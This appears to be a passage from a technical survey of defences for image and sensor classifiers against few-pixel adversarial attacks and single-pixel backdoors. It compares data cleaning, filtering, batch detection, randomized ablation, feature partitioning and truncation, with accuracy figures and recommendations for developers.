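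Adversarial training can remove a network's reliance on a planted pixel only if sPGD finds that pixel within its 20 steps. Gradients are already unreliable guides for sPGD on sAT and sTRADES models, so training might make the reliance harder for sPGD to detect instead of removing it. Testing this on CIFAR-10 with the one-step method Fast-LS-l0 would take about an hour.

### Cleaning the data

The One-Pixel Shortcut in its published form should be easy to detect. For each class and pixel position, a developer can count how many pictures share exactly the same colour there. All of them do at the planted position, which would be very unusual in ordinary photographs. Replacing that pixel with the average of its neighbours removes the shortcut. An attacker could vary the colour to escape this check, but the random-colour version does less damage.

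More general methods process every training picture. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), Liu, Zhao and Larson use simple image compression to restore CIFAR-10 accuracy to an average of 81.73% across 12 methods of making data unusable for training. That average doesn't show how well compression removes a single altered pixel. In *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024), Yu, Wang and Xia train a network to separate the planted changes from the pictures, and the changes they illustrate include the One-Pixel Shortcut.

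For backdoors with false labels, Tran and colleagues use the trace that the altered pictures leave inside a trained network:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each picture x in a class, record the outputs R(x) of a late layer, and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these outputs vary most.
4. Score each picture by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

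$$\tau(x) = \big((R(x)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have planted, and train a new network on the rest.

The trained network relies heavily on the trigger, so the altered pictures lie far from the others in this layer. The method provably separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the altered share of the class and σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group. If a tenth of the class is altered, this guarantee requires the averages to be at least about 7.7σ apart.

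The method removed all but seven of the 500 pictures of planes with a grey pixel. The new network misclassified 1.5% of planes with the trigger as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on unaltered pictures. The method also found all 500 pictures of cars with a brown pixel.

The defence fails on Weng and colleagues' correctly labelled poisoned pictures after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, only 50.1% of the pictures it removed contained the 3×3 trigger. Half of the pictures in the class contained the trigger, so removing pictures at random would have worked about as well.

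*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts this method to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning, where many participants train one model without pooling their data. The 2018 experiments are apparently still the most direct evidence on single-pixel triggers.

### Checking the finished model

Neural cleansing reconstructs the likely trigger from the trained model, adds it to pictures of all classes and retrains the model on them, so that the trigger no longer predicts any label. Weng and colleagues found that this works especially well after adversarial training. It reduced the success rate of their 3×3 trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 0%, and that of a 21×21 trigger on ImageNet from 65.4% to 1.1%. It is therefore a better choice than removing suspicious pictures for a developer who has to train adversarially on unchecked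 data.

The exhaustive one-pixel test can also expose a single-pixel backdoor. *TrojanZoo* finds that models with backdoors often have one pixel change that works on pictures in general, while clean models don't. A developer can look for a change that sends many different pictures to the same label. Grey and brown triggers aren't extreme colours, so finding them takes a finer grid of colours. Testing 125 colours at every position on 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures takes about two minutes at 100,000 classifications a second.

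*One-Pixel Signature* (2020) probes a model without real pictures, by changing one pixel at a time in a black image and recording how the output responds. For ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, the highest average response was 0.90 with a backdoor and 0.07 without one. On MNIST, the values were much closer, at 0.33 and 0.27, so a developer would need clean models of the same design for comparison.

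## Defences that can be added to adversarial training

A developer can filter each input before classifying it, check inputs for signs of an attack, or use a classifier whose answer provably stays the same when someone alters a few pixels. Filters and detectors take little computation but can't guarantee that an attack will fail. Provable classifiers make more mistakes on clean pictures, but they can be more accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, one of them provably gets 41.0% of test pictures right whatever an attacker does to 25 pixels. The best model trained on few-pixel attacks, sTRADES, gets at most 26.7% right when the attacker can change that many.

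### Filtering out the changed pixel

A single altered pixel often differs sharply from its neighbours, so a filter may be able to remove it. Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt (2023), in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on the three network designs from the original one-pixel attack. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures per network with differential evolution, then applied a 3×3 median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the nine values in the square centred on it. They also tried adding random noise to the whole picture instead.

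| Network | Correct before the attack | Broken by the attack | Rescued by the filter | Rescued by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 801 | 358 | 203 | 160 |
| Network in Network | 854 | 382 | 242 | 133 |
| VGG16 | 815 | 527 | 364 | 182 |

Across all nine networks that Arvidsson and colleagues trained, the filter stopped 2,201 of 3,336 adversarial examples, or 66%. The rate for each network was between 56% and 74%, although they summarise the filter as stopping half of the adversarial examples on average.

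However, the attacker in this experiment didn't know about the filter. Arvidsson and colleagues searched for pixels that fooled the unfiltered network and applied the filter only afterwards. An attacker who knew about the filter would apply it to every candidate picture during the search and choose different pixels.

A median filter limits a one-pixel attack less at edges than in smooth areas. If the attacker controls one of the nine values in a window, the median must lie between the fourth and fifth of the other eight when sorted. In a smooth area those eight might be 0.40, 0.42, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, so the attacker can only move the median between 0.45 and 0.47. On an edge with four values near 0.1 and four near 0.9, the attacker can move it almost anywhere from black to white. Each pixel also belongs to nine windows, so one change can affect up to nine pixels of the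 filtered picture.

The filter's effect on accuracy for clean pictures is also unknown. The filter sometimes made a network misclassify a picture on which the attack had failed, and Arvidsson and colleagues left those cases out of their results. A developer who wants a filter should train the network on filtered pictures and run the exhaustive one-pixel test with the filter in place.

Changing the training images helped in some cases. With rotated, shifted and zoomed copies, the All Convolutional Network classified 841 images correctly instead of 801, and the attack succeeded on 304 instead of 358. Adding noisy copies reduced successful attacks on Network in Network from 382 to 270, but lowered the All Convolutional Network's clean accuracy to 49.8%.

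Other methods try to repair only suspicious pixels. Arvidsson and colleagues cite one that replaces a pixel if it differs too much from its neighbours. Its reported protection rate is 90% to 92% for attacks on one to 15 pixels. An attacker who knows the threshold can pick a colour just inside it, so a developer should also test this kind of repair against an informed attacker.

### Detecting a batch of attacked pictures

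Some detectors judge a batch of pictures at once. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare incoming pictures with a stored set of clean ones, using the outputs of a late layer of the classifier. They measure how widely those outputs spread across the batch and how much each picture's outputs vary when they add random noise to it. To set the alarm threshold, they pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times and record how large a difference arises by chance. This keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

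USAD detected every batch of ten CIFAR-10 pictures when PGD had altered all ten, changing each colour value by up to 4/255. Zhou and colleagues then tested an attacker who also tried to make the batch look clean. USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. Measuring the spread alone would have detected only 18.6% of batches of ten, down from 100% under the original attack.

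Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks on 10 to 100 pixels, but the attack designed to evade the detector made small changes to every pixel. It is therefore still unknown how well USAD detects few-pixel attacks designed to evade it.

USAD's main weakness against one-pixel attacks is that clean pictures in a batch make altered ones harder to detect, so an attacker who needs only one altered picture to get through can hide it among clean ones. USAD flagged 90% of 50-picture batches when 20 pictures were altered, 35% when ten were, and 3.8% when none were.

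Batch detection makes more sense against an attacker who submits many altered pictures in a short time. A black-box search such as Sparse-RS may send thousands, but most are intermediate attempts that don't fool the network, so batch detection needs a separate test on them. Counting near-identical pictures from the same user would be a simpler check. A new camera or a change of season can also set off USAD, which detects any change in the pictures that affects its two measurements.

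### Voting on random sets of pixels

Randomized ablation gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use this procedure:

1. Hide all but k randomly chosen pixels in each training picture, and train a network on what remains.
2. To classify a new picture, make 1,000 copies with different random sets of k visible pixels. The class with the most votes is the candidate answer.
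3. Make 10,000 more copies to estimate that class's share of the vote.
4. Calculate how much of the vote an attacker could change. If the class would still have more than half, the answer is safe.

The network must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi store each colour value x together with 1 − x. A black pixel is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and a hidden pixel is six zeros.

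If k is 75, each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture is visible in 75/1,024, or 7.3%, of the possible copies, so changing one pixel can alter at most 7.3% of the votes. If "cat" has 70% of the vote, a one-pixel attacker can reduce it only to 62.7%, and "cat" still wins. Any class with more than 57.3% of the vote is safe from every one-pixel change, including changes to colours between the extremes.

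If the attacker may change ρ of a picture's d pixels, the largest share of the vote that can change is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

With k at 75, this is 41.4% for seven pixels, so the winning class needs more than 91.4% of the vote. For ten pixels it is 53.4%, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Each guarantee holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty, because the copies are only a sample.

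Revealing more pixels improves clean accuracy but gives each altered pixel more influence. The last column of the table shows the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test pictures are both correctly classified and provably safe.

| Visible pixels | Clean accuracy | Vote needed against one pixel | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.4% | 52.4% | 6 pixels |
| 50 | 74.2% | 54.9% | 7 pixels |
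| 75 | 78.3% | 57.3% | 7 pixels |
| 100 | 80.9% | 59.8% | 6 pixels |
| 150 | 85.2% | 64.6% | 4 pixels |

With 75 visible pixels, certified accuracy against seven-pixel attacks is therefore at least 50%. Against one-pixel attacks, it is between 50% and 78.3%. An undefended network of the same design has a clean accuracy of 93.0%, and sTRADES has 89.8%.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi showed the network 1,000 of 50,176 pixels. Clean accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network, and the median guarantee covered changes to as many as 16 pixels.

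Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, calculated the guarantee more precisely, which raised the best CIFAR-10 median from seven pixels to ten. On ImageNet, the right class provably stayed among the top three for 69.2% of pictures when an attacker could change five pixels. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) places ablation in a wider framework that also covers guarantees based on added noise. This sampling is slow. Jia and colleagues' version uses up to 100,000 copies and takes 5.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on a desktop graphics card.

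### Giving each network its own pixels

Feature partitioning removes the random sampling. Each small network gets its own pixels, so one altered pixel can change only one vote, as with tree ensembles that divide a table's variables into separate groups. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* uses 115 networks for CIFAR-10, each of which receives every 115th pixel, about nine in all.

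A second round of voting between the two leading classes strengthens the guarantee. Each network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so networks that voted for other classes in the first round also affect the result.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 64.7% | 10 pixels |
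| Feature partitioning | 75.0% | 10 pixels |
| Feature partitioning, 115 networks | 62.4% | 13 pixels |

The 115-network version takes about seven milliseconds per picture, which is over 700 times faster than Jia and colleagues' version of ablation. Its guarantee is also certain, rather than 95% likely to hold.

With 180 networks, feature partitioning reaches a certified accuracy of 41.0% against any 25 changed pixels, but this doesn't make it the better choice for most users. Even if the 180-network version had a clean accuracy of 62.4%, on these figures it would give more right answers than sTRADES only if attackers altered more than about two thirds of all pictures. It suits systems where mistakes under attack matter far more than mistakes on unaltered pictures.

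A developer could instead run feature partitioning alongside sTRADES and send a picture to a person when the two models disagree. If the partitioned model classifies a picture correctly and is provably safe against changes to any ten of its pixels, then any ten-pixel attack on that picture that fools sTRADES must cause a disagreement. With the 75.0% version, this guarantee covers at least half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The drawback is many false alarms, because the gap in clean accuracy means the two models disagree on at least 14.8% of clean pictures.

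If the attacker can only place one square patch, defences designed for patches give stronger guarantees. BagCert, one such defence, has a certified accuracy of 60.0% against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10. Zhong and Liu's model trained on such patches kept 55.9% accuracy, but only against the attacks they tried. *CertMask* (2025) introduces a newer certified defence and tests it on CIFAR-10 with patches covering 0.4% and 2.4% of the image.

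Guarantees against patch attacks can depend heavily on the patch's shape. A specialised version of ablation certifies 57.7% of pictures against 5×5 patches, but for 24-pixel rectangles the share ranges from zero to 72.7%, depending on the rectangle's dimensions.

Exact verification doesn't change the network, so a developer can use it to check an adversarially trained model if it is small enough. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verified 85.9% of candidate cases against five-pixel changes on convolutional networks, compared with 61.4% for the best earlier verifier.

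### Choosing the nearest box

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) replaces the neural network with Box-NN, a much simpler classifier that uses a set of boxes. Each box belongs to a class and gives an allowed range for every pixel. Box-NN assigns a picture the class of the nearest box, measuring distance as the number of pixels outside that box's ranges.

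Suppose a handwritten 7 has three pixels outside the nearest "7" box and 20 outside the nearest box of any other class. Changing one pixel moves each distance by at most one. After eight changes, the distances are at worst 11 and 12, so the answer is still 7. In general, the answer can't change if the number of changed pixels is less than half the gap between the two distances.

Box-NN has a median guarantee of 13 pixels on MNIST, compared with 12 for feature partitioning. On Fashion-MNIST the median is 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation. But the other methods certify more images when the attacker can change only a few pixels, so Box-NN is a poor choice against one-pixel attacks. Pal and colleagues also found Box-NN hard to train on more complicated images.

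### Dropping the extreme terms

Truncation can be combined with adversarial training. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) builds the truncation rule from Delgosha and colleagues' two-class classifier into a neural network. Each neuron in the first layer drops the k largest and k smallest products of inputs and weights, then sums the rest.

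A neuron that adds the products 0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 gets 1.2. If an attacker changes one input so that the first product becomes −50, the sum falls to −49.1. If the neuron instead drops the largest and smallest products before adding, its truncated sum is 0.9 before the attack and 0.4 after it, when the dropped products are 0.5 and −50. The attacker can still shift the result, but one enormous value can't control it.

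Beliaev and colleagues trained networks with and without truncation on Sparse-RS attacks that changed ten pixels. They then attacked the finished networks with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy | 3 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training only | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, with truncation | 98.7% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training only | 87.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
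| CIFAR-10, with truncation | 87.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% |

They conclude that adversarial training alone fails against l0 attacks. That is true of their MNIST network, but their CIFAR-10 network kept some robustness. Their training attack was limited to 300 queries, and they updated the altered pictures only periodically. Zhong and Liu generated new attacks for every batch, using gradients and a much larger pixel budget, and their sTRADES method later reached 71.6% accuracy against ten-pixel attacks.

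The permitted pixel values differed as well. Beliaev and colleagues wanted a defence against changes of any size, so they let the attacker go far outside the valid range, by a factor of 100 in some tests. The Pointwise Attack then needed to change a median of one pixel to fool the MNIST network without truncation, compared with 13 within the valid range. An ordinary image file can't store values outside that range, so the failure on MNIST is only weak evidence about attacks on image files.

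Truncation still looks useful within the valid range. On CIFAR-10, it raised the median number of pixels that the Pointwise Attack needed to change from three to 17. It adds little computation and barely changed clean accuracy. But Beliaev and colleagues tested it only with black-box attacks, and accuracy was still falling when the attacks reached their query limit. Against eight-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 61.3% after 1,000 queries to 53.1% after 5,000. Apparently no one has tested truncation together with sTRADES.

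### Range checks and redundant sensors

Raw sensor data may contain values that an image file couldn't, so a developer should reject any reading that the instrument can't physically produce. The limits should come from the instrument's specifications, not normal operation, because a real fault can push readings well outside their usual range. But a range check does little against subtle attacks. Most of Zhuo and colleagues' one-variable attacks, which change a reading by 10% or 20%, would pass it.

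Redundant sensors are a stronger defence. If three thermometers measure the same temperature and the classifier receives their median, one false reading can't move that median outside the range of the other two. For example, if the two correct readings are 70.1 and 70.4 degrees, the median stays between those values. This works only if the attacker can't reach two of the thermometers, so they should be on separate parts of the plant's network.

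Feature partitioning can use a plant's existing redundancy. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* tests it on weather data with 128 variables, counting a prediction as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. One version was correct 85.3% of the time with a median guarantee of one variable, and another was correct 76.1% of the time with a median guarantee of four. Ablation did worse than both, at 75.2% with a guarantee of one, partly because it doesn't work with boosted trees and had to use linear models.

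The guarantee also covers altered training data. An intruder who controlled a sensor while the developer was collecting data could have falsified its value in every record. In a partitioned model, that sensor still affects only one vote, in training and in use, as long as the labels are genuine. Ablation and one-variable adversarial training don't guarantee this.

If an intruder could take over several sensors at once, the developer should put them in the same group, so that the intruder gains only one vote. Sensors that measure similar things but are protected separately should go in different groups, so that each model has enough information to predict well.

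### Which combination suits which attacker

| The attacker can | Main defence | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| change one pixel of an image | sTRADES | a median filter, if it passes the exhaustive test |
| change up to ten pixels | sTRADES | feature partitioning as a second opinion |
| change about 25 pixels anywhere | feature partitioning, if mistakes under attack matter most | human review of uncertain cases |
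| place one patch of known shape | a certified patch defence | a model trained on that shape, as a second opinion |
| submit many altered pictures | sTRADES | batch detection and limits on queries |
| falsify one sensor | one-variable adversarial training | authentication, range checks and redundant sensors |
| falsify one sensor in the training data too | feature partitioning | authentication during data collection |

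Nobody appears to have published tests of these combinations, and adding a defence doesn't always help. In Pozdnyakov and colleagues' tests on plant data, FGSM training combined with rounding did much worse against PGD than adversarial training alone. A developer should therefore attack both the complete system, including its filters and alarms, and the adversarially trained model alone, and compare the results.
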